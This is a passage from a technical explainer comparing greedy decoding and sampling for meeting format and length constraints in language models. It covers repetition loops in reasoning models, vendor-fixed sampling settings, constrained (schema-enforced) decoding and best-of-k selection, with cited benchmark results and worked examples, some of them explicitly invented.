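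To hit an exact length, the decoder collects the main model's most probable next tokens as candidates. The second model predicts the value that would follow each candidate, and the decoder picks the candidate whose prediction best matches the number of tokens that should remain. This rule is neither greedy decoding nor sampling, because the main model's probabilities only determine which tokens become candidates.

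Tests of the method used a version of *LIFEBENCH* with targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens. Deviation is the average distance from the target as a percentage of the target.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Length score | Deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 30.9 | 71% |
| Countdown prompt | 28.8 | 141% |
| Length Value Model | 64.8 | 44% |
| Eight rounds of revision | 71.3 | 14% |
| Eight rounds of revision with the Length Value Model | 83.6 | 6% |

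Much larger models given only an ordinary prompt scored below 64.8, with GPT-5.4 at 37.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning at 53.2. Token targets are especially hard, as Retkowski and Waibel also found, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would meet a word limit. The countdown prompt's poor result may also be partly due to the use of token targets, or to the small model's difficulty following the countdown rules.

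The experiment also gives a rare hint about greedy decoding. With only one candidate in the list, the method reduced to greedy decoding and had a length score of 29.3 and a deviation of 100%. With 128 candidates, the score was 72.1 and the deviation 19%. Choosing the most probable tokens therefore led to badly wrong lengths, while choosing less probable ones could bring the length much closer to the target. Random sampling wouldn't necessarily pick those tokens, because it doesn't account for the remaining length.

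These scores measure only length, and a rule that can pick the 128th most probable token may make the text worse. Decoding also took 4.55 times as long as usual when the second model ran at every step, and 1.9 times as long when it ran only where the main model was uncertain.

### Asking for brevity and capping the output

An instruction to be brief makes shorter output more likely, but it controls length only loosely. In Retkowski and Waibel's experiments, summaries averaged 162 words when the prompt didn't mention length, 136 when it asked for a "brief" summary and 127 when it asked for a "short" one. The spread for "brief" was 50 words, so many brief summaries were longer than the average summary written without a length instruction. A checker can't score compliance with such an instruction without adding its own numerical limit.

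A cap on output tokens is a software setting that stops generation after a fixed number of tokens, so it guarantees the limit under both greedy decoding and sampling. But a cap that isn't mentioned in the prompt doesn't affect what the model writes before the cutoff, so the text may end mid-sentence. The truncated reply can then break another constraint, for example by missing a required closing phrase or the last brace of a JSON object.

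In another test of the *Length Value Model*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was given school mathematics problems. When a cap reduced the average solution length to about 200 tokens, the model solved about 6% of the problems, because most solutions ended before reaching an answer. It solved about 63% at the same average length when the decoder instead gave more weight to tokens likely to lead to a shorter solution.

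A low cap can also distort a comparison of decoding strategies. Song and colleagues found that sampled replies were usually longer than greedy ones, in which case the cap cuts off more of the sampled replies.

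## Does the answer change for reasoning models and for hosted models with fixed settings?

Greedy decoding is riskier for reasoning models because it can make them repeat themselves endlessly before they answer. For some leading hosted models, the service accepts only its own sampling settings, so users can no longer choose greedy decoding.

A reasoning model writes a working text, often thousands of tokens long, before the answer. The decoder picks every token of both, but a format checker normally reads only the answer, so a stray word in the working text doesn't break a constraint by itself. The model can also use the working text to draft and correct its answer. If asked for three sentences about the tides, for example, it can count the sentences in its draft and cut a fourth. In the Taboo experiment, reasoning nearly eliminated gpt-oss-20b's violations under greedy decoding, although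 a repetition penalty may explain part of the drop.

If a reasoning model never finishes its reasoning, it gives no answer, so it fails any constraint that requires the answer to contain something, such as an opening phrase, three sentences or a JSON object.

### How a repetition loop works

Suppose a model writes the sentence "Let me count the sentences again" twice in its working text. Models tend to copy patterns from recent text, so a third copy becomes more likely. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), the probability of repeating keeps rising with the number of earlier repeats. Once another copy is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding selects it, which raises the probability again. The loop then usually continues until the output reaches its token cap.

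Sampling can leave the loop at every repeat, and is most likely to do so early on. Suppose the probability of repeating is 0.6, then 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the only alternative at each step leads out of the loop. After these four steps, the model is still looping 41% of the time at T = 1, 64% at T = 0.5, and 100% with greedy decoding. If the probability of repeating reaches 0.99 and stays there, sampling at T = 1 takes about 100 more steps on average to leave the loop.

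This explains why loops last, but not why they start. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace them to errors in what the model has learned. Suppose that, at some point in the training examples, the writer makes progress 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn. If the model can't tell which of five possible next steps is the right one, it spreads the 70% evenly over them:

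probability of restating = 0.3, probability of each possible next step = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, although the training examples usually moved on.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on path-finding puzzles with these proportions. Greedy decoding solved 5.48% of them, fewer than the 20% expected from guessing. They then added wrong turns to the training examples so the model could learn to explore. At T = 1, this version solved about 72%, but its solutions were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

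In another version of the puzzle, all five choices were equally good and the model had only slight preferences among them, but its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive returns to the same point. Greedy decoding kept trying the same paths and solved 44% of the puzzles, while sampling solved about 99%. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the model's errors are small, but only partly solves the problem when they are large.

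### How often real models loop

Pipis and colleagues also tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. They drew 20 replies per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a cap of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted a reply as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. The table shows the results for greedy decoding.

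| Model | Replies that loop at T = 0 |
| --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Larger models looped less than smaller ones of the same family. The OpenThinker3 models were trained on QwQ-32B's output but looped more than QwQ-32B, which supports the explanation that learning errors cause looping.

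Several instruction-tuned models from the same families, which don't write out long reasoning before answering, rarely looped. Good results with greedy decoding on ordinary chat models therefore don't show that it is safe for reasoning models.

These rates probably overstate the risk for a request like the one about the tides. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the harder contest problems but 13% of the easier ones, and most format constraints come with much easier questions. The models are also small and date from 2025 or earlier.

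The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, because they looped more on the easier problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," which concerns only how to present the answer. Pipis and colleagues offer this only as a preliminary explanation, but it suggests that a model can get stuck in a loop while thinking about format.

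### Does sampling improve the final result?

Fewer loops don't always lead to a better score. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models call an outside tool when they need one and then use what it returns. Of its 1,000 tasks, 750 require a tool, and in these the tool returns a value, such as an unexpected share price, that contradicts what the model probably remembers.

Soni ran QwQ-32B with greedy decoding and again with sampling, at a temperature the paper doesn't give. A program judged tool use correct in 75.47% of the 750 tasks with greedy decoding and 75.60% with sampling, a difference of one task. Replies that degenerated into repetition fell from 34 per 1,000 with greedy decoding to 22 per 1,000 with sampling. A drop was expected, but the numbers are small enough that this one could be due to chance.

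Even if sampling had removed every loop, it could have fixed only 3.4% of the replies. Avoiding loops therefore helps little when a model rarely loops, but it could help a lot when a model loops on half its replies. Soni's score also measures tool use, so it is weak evidence about format.

Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, varied the temperature more finely, testing six models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. The models wrote programs that simulate mechanical systems such as pendulums and simple vehicles, and an automatic check compared each simulation with an expert's version. Each run of the benchmark had 1,000 tests.

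Without reasoning, two Gemma 4 models performed about the same as temperature changed, much as Qwen 2.5-3B kept to a number-only format at every temperature in *Reliability Under Randomness*. The other models did worse as the temperature rose. Ministral-3 fell the most, from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. But gpt-oss:20b, reasoning at medium effort, did better at higher temperatures.

This result fits the idea that reasoning changes which setting works best, but it is evidence about task success rather than format compliance. A well-formed program can still produce a failed simulation if a mass is wrong or a joint is misplaced. Only one model in the temperature test ran with more than minimal reasoning, and the researchers did not check whether its gain came from fewer loops.

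Their separate comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning runs can't settle the question either, because temperature generally changed along with reasoning. They generally used T = 0 without reasoning and each model's default temperature, usually around 1, with it. With reasoning on, success rose from 81.1% to 86.0% for gemma4:31b and fell from 82.1% to 77.9% for qwen3.6:27b.

### What the makers of open models recommend

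The makers of open reasoning models generally recommend sampling. Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". DeepSeek's model card for V4 recommends a temperature of 1.0 without top-p truncation, but does not warn against greedy decoding.

| Model and use | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
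| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking, precise coding | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none given |
| DeepSeek V4 (0813 version), agent tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | none given |

The Qwen3.6 values come from copies of the model card in *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* and on Interfaze's site. The values for the later DeepSeek version come from FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

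The lower temperature for precise coding suggests that the Qwen team expects more randomness to hurt exact output, although the model card gives no measurements of format compliance. The invented scores for the first token of the tides reply give a 16% chance of a wrong opening at the coding settings and a 33% chance at the general ones. A reasoning model that has just planned to open with "In short" should give "In" a much higher probability, which would lower both figures.

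Recommended settings can include penalties that affect format more than temperature does. PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives two different sets of values for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode. One set includes a presence penalty of 1.5, which subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared in the output.

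Such a penalty discourages required repetition as well as loops. In the earlier example of ten sentences that must begin with "Tides", the penalty lowers the probability of "Tides" from 0.9 to 0.67 from the second sentence on, if the single wrong token has not yet appeared. The chance of ten correct openings at T = 1 then falls from 35% to 2%, while greedy decoding would still get all ten right.

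Anyone who runs an open model can also sample the reasoning and then switch to greedy decoding for the answer. This should avoid most loops while keeping random sampling errors out of the answer being checked, but none of these studies tested it.

### Hosted models that fix the settings

Anthropic removed control over sampling with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error, as *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) explains. The guide recommends leaving these settings out and steering the output through the prompt.

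The rule is much the same for Claude Fable 5.1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says that users cannot turn reasoning off, and that temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p 0.99 or unset, so users can't request greedy decoding. According to LiteLLM, they also can't prefill the reply, the method that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's summary lengths almost independent of temperature.

Some intermediary services hide the restriction. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says the service ignores the three sampling settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A researcher who sends a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter could then report sampled replies as greedy.

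Whether an OpenAI model accepts sampling settings depends on the model and on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's forum, shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 is an exception and allows temperature and top-p when the effort is "none". Another forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more models now do this, and that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request leaves out the effort, while GPT-5.5 does not, because their default efforts differ.

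OpenAI's newer models vary in whether they offer a reasoning effort of "none". OpenAI's guide lists it for GPT-5.6, and its later guide lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose lowest effort is "low". GPT-6 Astra doesn't support it either, according to the reseller EvoLink. If the same rule still applies, users can't control temperature on Astra or Sol, and can control it on Terra only by turning reasoning off.

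That would often be a bad trade for format compliance. In the experiments on real models, changing the temperature within the ordinary range usually moved compliance by a few points, while reasoning cut violations by 23 points in the Taboo experiment. But that experiment covered only one model and one kind of constraint.

Google's Gemini 3 models still had adjustable sampling settings when *3DCodeBench* and *StepBench* tested them in 2026. In *StepBench*, Gemini 3 Flash gave unreadable replies more often at T = 0. Repetitive loops could explain this, but the paper does not show that they do.

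Where the temperature is fixed, users can still change the prompt, the reasoning effort and the output cap. The wording of the prompt can make a large difference even at T = 1.0, as the countdown method did for GPT-4.1. Higher effort gives the model more room to check its draft, but it also requires a higher cap. DeepSeek recommends a context window of at least 384,000 tokens for its most intensive reasoning mode, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* guide says this is necessary to avoid cutting the output short. Users can also check the reply and resend the request if the format is wrong, since the model samples and may comply the second time.

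## What happens when the decoder itself enforces the format?

If the decoder blocks every token that would break the format, greedy decoding and sampling both produce valid output. The main exceptions are when the text reaches its token limit or the software doesn't support the format. The content can still be wrong, and blocking tokens sometimes makes it worse.

### How blocking works

Suppose a program asks how many high tides most coasts have each day. It needs a JSON object with one field, "tides", that holds a whole number. The software first turns this schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them:

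| State | What can come next |
| --- | --- |
| Start | {"tides": |
| Number expected | A digit |
| Number begun | Another digit or the closing brace |
| Object closed | The token that ends the reply |

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that the decoder then runs for each token:

1. Update the automaton's state to match the text so far.
2. Find every token that leaves a valid ending reachable.
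3. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Pick a token, greedily or by sampling, and stop if it ends the reply.

Steps 3 and 4 give each valid token this probability:

new probability = model's probability / total probability of all valid tokens

The table applies the loop to invented probabilities. For simplicity, it treats everything up to the colon as one token.

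| Step | Model's probabilities | After blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sure 0.7, {"tides": 0.3 | {"tides": 1 |
| 2 | quotation mark 0.5, 2 0.4, 1 0.1 | 2 0.8, 1 0.2 |
| 3 | } 0.9, comma 0.06, 0 0.04 | } 0.957, 0 0.043 |
| 4 | end of reply 0.8, more text 0.2 | end of reply 1 |

Without blocking, greedy decoding would start with "Sure". Even after a correct start, it would write the number as quoted text. With blocking, it produces {"tides": 2}, which is valid and correct. Sampling at T = 1 also produces a valid object every time, but it gives the right number in only 0.8 × 0.957, or 77%, of replies. The rest contain 1, 20 or another wrong number.

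Real schemas need larger automata, and JSON with unlimited nesting needs a grammar that tracks open brackets. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two widely used tools. XGrammar prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and slowed most models by 9% to 13%.

Enforcement can save time, because the software can insert a token without running the model when only one token is valid. On function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token with a tool that does this, compared with 15.4 for the model alone.

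### When enforced output is still invalid

Most tools check only that some valid ending exists, not that it fits within the token cap. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decoder that keeps opening braces. Each brace is valid when the decoder adds it, but the output is invalid if it reaches the cap before the decoder closes them all.

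Their own method also counts the remaining tokens and blocks any token that would leave too few to complete a valid reply. This guarantees a valid reply within the token limit, if one exists.

Repetition can also use up the cap. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that endless repetition occurs under JSON schemas too, more often with smaller models. A schema usually allows almost any text inside a string, so blocking invalid tokens can't stop a loop there. Greedy decoding is more prone to loops than sampling, so it may produce more cut-off objects, but none of these papers compares the two.

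Truncation is common in practice. In *templar* (2026), a system for radiology report templates, 115 of 409 JSON outputs from locally run models failed strict parsing, mostly because they were truncated.

The other exception is a schema that the software can't fully enforce. Geng and colleagues tested six tools on nearly 10,000 real schemas and found that the best one supported twice as many as the worst. Tools from commercial model providers supported the fewest schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted. One tool, Outlines, often failed because it took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process some common rules, such as limits on the number of items in a list. These results date from January 2025, so the tools may support more schemas now.

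Some rules are hard for any tool to enforce. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* gives the example of a list whose items must all differ, which requires the software to remember every earlier item. It is therefore still worth running an ordinary validator on the finished reply.

### Does temperature affect validity without enforcement?

Within the usual range, temperature seems to have little effect on whether ordinary models produce valid structured output. The largest measured effect comes from a diffusion language model, which starts with a reply of masked positions and fills in several at a time instead of writing from left to right.

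*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) tested two such models on function calls, which specify an action for a program to take and the values to use. The table shows the results for JSON calls from the "live" part of a standard benchmark.

| Model and decoding | Valid, not enforced | Correct, not enforced | Correct, enforced |
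| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream-7B, greedy | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Dream-7B, T = 1 | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, greedy | 89.5% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA-8B, T = 1 | 84.7% | 56.6% | 63.3% |

Sampling lowered Dream-7B's accuracy almost entirely by producing more invalid calls. Only valid calls can be correct, so dividing the second column by the first gives the share of valid calls that were correct. That share was 74% with greedy decoding and 71% with sampling. Enforcing the format prevented the invalid calls and so restored most of the lost accuracy.

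An effect this large is unlikely in ordinary models. A diffusion model draws the tokens for several positions independently within a step, so they may not fit together. Dang and Ermon give the example of a two-character number that could be "1." or ".1", where the model might draw a full stop for both positions and produce "..". An ordinary model avoids this particular error because it conditions each token on the ones before it. The effect was smaller even in the other diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, which lost only about 5 points of validity under sampling.

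*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) found a much smaller effect in an ordinary model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model translated 40 requirements for a vehicle, such as staying in the blue region until it reaches the brown one, into logical formulas, with ten attempts per requirement at each temperature. The syntax was invalid in 6 of 400 formulas (1.5%) at T = 0.3, 6 (1.5%) at T = 0.7 and 14 (3.5%) at T = 1.0. The difference could be due to chance, especially since errors on the same requirement are likely to recur. The test did not include greedy decoding.

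Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, ran a wider temperature comparison on JSON. They gave six models about 80 prompts with schemas and drew ten replies per prompt at each of nine temperatures. They measured whether the replies to one prompt had the same structure, not whether they were valid:

consistency = (1 / (1 + 2s))^20

Here s is the spread of the similarity scores between replies, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score falls from 1 when s is 0 to 0.15 when s is 0.05, so the average is close to the share of prompts for which the structure did not vary.

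| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.860 | 0.757 | 0.704 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Nova Pro | 0.722 | 0.787 | 0.673 |

Only Claude 3.5 Haiku became clearly less consistent as the temperature rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop amounts to about one prompt. Both are older models. A model that makes the same mistake every time would still get a perfect consistency score.

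In AI4RA's *2026 04 20 structured outputs ablation* (2026), gpt-oss-120b extracted data from 28 grant notices, five times each, at a temperature of 0.1. When the decoder didn't enforce the schema, none of the replies matched it, because the model renamed fields. For example, it wrote "total_intended_award_amount" instead of "total_intended_amount". The low temperature didn't help, because the model gave the wrong names higher probability than the correct ones.

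Chavan found a similar pattern in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With greedy decoding and no enforcement, each model gave 11 to 14 valid replies out of 14. The failures persisted in a small follow-up test with three samples at each of three temperatures.

Basic JSON syntax may be easy for many ordinary models. In *LatentMD* (2026), nine models produced parseable JSON in every test, even with five or more levels of nesting, so greedy decoding could not improve the parse rate. Output that parses can still have the wrong fields, however. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) recommends a temperature of 0.5 or lower for strict output structure, but its figures measure whether repeated runs agree rather than whether the output follows the format.

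### Valid form with wrong content

Enforcement can make every reply valid without making many more of them correct. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four models on 300 restaurant orders at temperature 0. The models had to turn each order into a JSON object, reject it, or ask for clarification. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a prompt that described the schema, and the second is for the same prompt with enforcement.

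| Model | Valid | Fully correct | Unsafe order accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, enforcing the format produced 94 more valid replies but only 13 more correct ones, and the gain in correct replies could be due to chance. Enforcement did reduce the number of unsafe orders the model accepted, such as orders for dishes containing something the customer was allergic to.

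A schema could not have prevented the remaining errors. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, Qwen3-30B-A3B ordered two with avocado. The schema can require the quantity to be a whole number, but it can't check that number against the customer's request.

Enforcement can also lower accuracy. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with under 2 billion parameters on puzzles that included arithmetic, logic and tracking objects. Enforcing a schema that allowed only the answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

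The loss is smaller for someone who can use only valid replies. Without enforcement, many correct answers came in objects that did not fit the schema, so only 12.0% of replies were both correct and valid, compared with 11.0% under enforcement. Enforcement mainly changed how replies failed, raising the share that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program that checks only the format would accept all of these wrong replies.

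In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into JSON. All 200 objects were valid even without format enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct objects from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

Blocking invalid tokens should not do this by itself. If a greedy reply is already valid, every token in it is allowed, so blocking leaves it unchanged. Under sampling, blocking should also change very little when nearly every reply is valid. Li's results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B fit this. In Ray's test, the software may have been stricter than the schema, for example by fixing the order of the fields, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way. Ray's result is a good reason to test the exact software in use, but it is weak evidence that blocking invalid tokens harms content.

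SmolLM2-1.7B, another of Ray's models, became more accurate with enforcement. Chavan's results, all from greedy decoding, were also mostly positive. All five models reached 100% validity, and the average content score for Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.77 to 0.99 with XGrammar. On one receipt, two models had written prices as quoted text, such as "4.98". When the decoder blocked the quotation mark, they wrote the correct number, much as in the tides example.

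Other errors remained. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call with or without enforcement. This reply was still valid because the schema required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls, but the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The type of task probably explains part of the difference between Ray's results and Chavan's. Copying a price from a receipt takes little reasoning, while arithmetic is harder for a small model that must start its answer immediately. In a smaller study by Ray with four models, 26.8% of replies were correct when the schema had room only for the answer. Adding a field for a short explanation raised this to 36.5%, and letting the model finish its reasoning before the decoder enforced the format raised it to 40.7%, with every reply valid.

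Larger comparisons also give mixed results. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models with five combinations of prompting and JSON enforcement. The right combination could make weaker models produce valid structure, but it also increased the number of content errors. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that enforcement improved accuracy by up to 4% on tasks such as school mathematics problems.

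### How blocking distorts the model's choices

Blocking can also favour a reply that would be rare among the model's valid replies without blocking. Suppose a JSON field for the main cause of tides accepts only "Sun" or "Moon". The model starts with "Sun" 60% of the time, but in 95% of those cases it would continue with "and Moon", which the schema forbids. It starts with "Moon" 40% of the time and stops there in 90% of those cases.

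| Value | Model's probability of this exact value | Share of the model's valid replies | Sampling with blocking | Greedy with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 8% | 60% | 100% |
| Moon | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 92% | 40% | 0% |

"Sun" and "Moon" are both valid starts, so the decoder blocks nothing at the first step. After "Sun", it blocks "and", which forces the value to end there. Without blocking, 92% of the model's valid replies would be "Moon", but sampling with blocking produces "Sun" 60% of the time, and greedy decoding always does. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes sampling worse, raising the share of "Sun" replies to 69%.

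*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a general formula for the distortion. Let V be the total probability of valid tokens multiplied over a reply's steps, as described earlier. Then, for any two valid replies:

odds with blocking = model's odds × (V of the second reply / V of the first)

The model's odds of "Sun" against "Moon" are 0.03 / 0.36, and V is 0.05 for "Sun" and 0.9 for "Moon". The odds with blocking are therefore (0.03 / 0.36) × (0.9 / 0.05) = 1.5, which matches 60% against 40%. Blocking favours replies with a low V, where the decoder changed the model's choices most strongly.

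Blocking invalid tokens can have a large effect even when the model gives every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* describes a format that accepts 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. A model that gives all 32 five-digit strings equal probability should produce 00000 in one of every 17 valid outputs, on average. With blocking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it starts with 0 half the time and every later 1 is then blocked.

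The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which draws whole replies without blocking any tokens and discards the invalid ones. It preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid replies. In the example about the cause of tides, 39% of replies are valid, so it needs 2.6 attempts on average. If one reply in 1,000 were valid, it would need an average of 1,000 attempts.

The look-ahead rule described earlier, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a valid reply will follow, would avoid the waste. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance "expected future grammaticality". The chance is 0.05 for "Sun" and 0.9 for "Moon", so the weights are 0.03 and 0.36. Even greedy decoding would choose "Moon" with these weights.

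The exact rule is usually impractical, but sequential Monte Carlo, which Dang and colleagues build on, approximates it by generating many replies in parallel. Suppose 60 of 100 replies begin with "Sun" and 40 with "Moon". When the decoder forces the "Sun" replies to end, each gets a weight of 0.05, the total probability of the tokens still allowed. Each "Moon" reply gets 0.9. The weights add up to 3 for "Sun" and 36 for "Moon", so drawing 100 new replies in proportion to them gives about 8 with "Sun" and 92 with "Moon".

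The disadvantage is the computation needed to generate so many replies. Dang and colleagues reduced the number needed by adding a small statistical model that estimates which tokens are likely to lead to a valid ending.

Reddy and colleagues propose another approach, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft and the decoder then enforces the format on output conditioned on that draft. Chavan suggests this could recover the missing email call, since the draft might include both calls, but did not test it.

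### Which constraints suit enforcement?

Enforcement works well when a program can identify, from an unfinished reply, which tokens would make compliance impossible. A required opening such as "In short" is the easiest case, because the decoder only has to force a few tokens. Enforcement also works well for dates in a fixed form, labels from a short list and a set closing sentence. The Taboo experiment showed that it works well for banned strings too, though the model can still use a synonym.

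A decoder can enforce a count if the program can recognise each item. A list of exactly three strings is easy to enforce, but sentences are harder to count because of the earlier problem with full stops in "Dr." and decimals. A schema could specify three strings with one sentence each, but the model might still put two sentences in one string. A decoder can also force a reply to end at 50 words, but this may cut off the last sentence, so the length-steering methods start guiding the text towards its ending earlier.

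Rules that link distant parts of a text can make the automaton too large. Dang and Ermon enforced the layout of small Sudoku puzzles and the digits already filled in, but not the rules for rows, columns and boxes, because the automaton would have grown exponentially.

Tone and relevance are unsuitable for enforcement by the decoder because almost any unfinished reply could still become friendly or return to the question, so the decoder can rarely block a token safely. For example, if someone wants a friendly explanation of tides in a JSON object, the decoder can enforce the JSON format, but the friendliness depends on the prompt and the model.

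## Can several samples and a checker beat one greedy answer?

Several samples and a checker usually beat one greedy reply, provided the checker is reliable and the model complies at least some of the time. This method, called best-of-k, draws k replies and keeps the one the checker scores highest. It uses more computation than drawing a single sample, but only one of the k replies has to comply. Greedy decoding gains almost nothing from extra attempts because it gives nearly the same reply each time.

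If each sample complies with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

chance of at least one compliant reply = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model is asked for exactly three sentences about the tides, and 30% of its samples comply. The probability that at least one of eight samples complies is then 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. If the compliance rate is 1%, eight samples raise the chance to only 8%, and if it is 0, no number of samples helps.

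### Why averages rise more slowly

The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and applying it to a benchmark average overstates the gain. Suppose p is 0.6 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, so that the average is 0.3. Eight samples fix nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so compliance reaches about 50%, not the 94% that the formula gives for the average.

Retkowski and Waibel measured how compliance rises with the number of samples. They drew up to eight summaries of each video transcript from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept the one closest to the target length, so the kept summary complied if any of them did. With a target of 200 words, 28.7% of single summaries complied. If every transcript had that same chance of yielding a compliant summary, eight samples would raise the rate to 93%, but the measured rate was 74.2%.

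*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) represents such differences in p with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, the average chance that all k samples fail is:

failure rate = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × ... × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

With a = 0.79 and b = 1.96, the formula matches the measured compliance for one and two summaries. It then predicts 73% for eight summaries, close to the measured 74.2%.

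When a is below 1, many transcripts have a p close to zero, and these hard cases make up most of the failures that remain as k grows. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the average failure rate for large k, which falls in proportion to k^(−a). Doubling an already large number of samples would therefore remove about 42% of the remaining failures here. For a single prompt with p = 0.3, going from 8 samples to 16 cuts the failure rate by 94%.

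### Choosing the closest summary

The table gives the compliance rates that Retkowski and Waibel measured at T = 0.7 with prefilling.

| Samples | 50 words | 100 words | 150 words | 200 words | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 84.3% | 57.3% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 75.3% | 43.7% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 88.5% | 60.0% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 74.2% | 5.4% |

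Going by the earlier temperature results, greedy decoding would probably have scored about 80% for 50 words, well below two samples.

Selection did little for the 50-token target because almost every summary was far too long. Asking for 40 words instead of 50 tokens raised single-sample compliance to 51.8%, and choosing from three samples then raised it to 84.4%. With three samples, asking for 250 words to get 200 raised compliance from 53.1% to 83.2%. Correcting the typical length before sampling therefore works better than sampling alone.

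Selecting by length did not seem to harm quality. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the selected summaries to ordinary ones 50.3% of the time. But it compared only the 100 pairs per target that were closest in length, so the test is weak evidence about cases where selection changed the length a lot.

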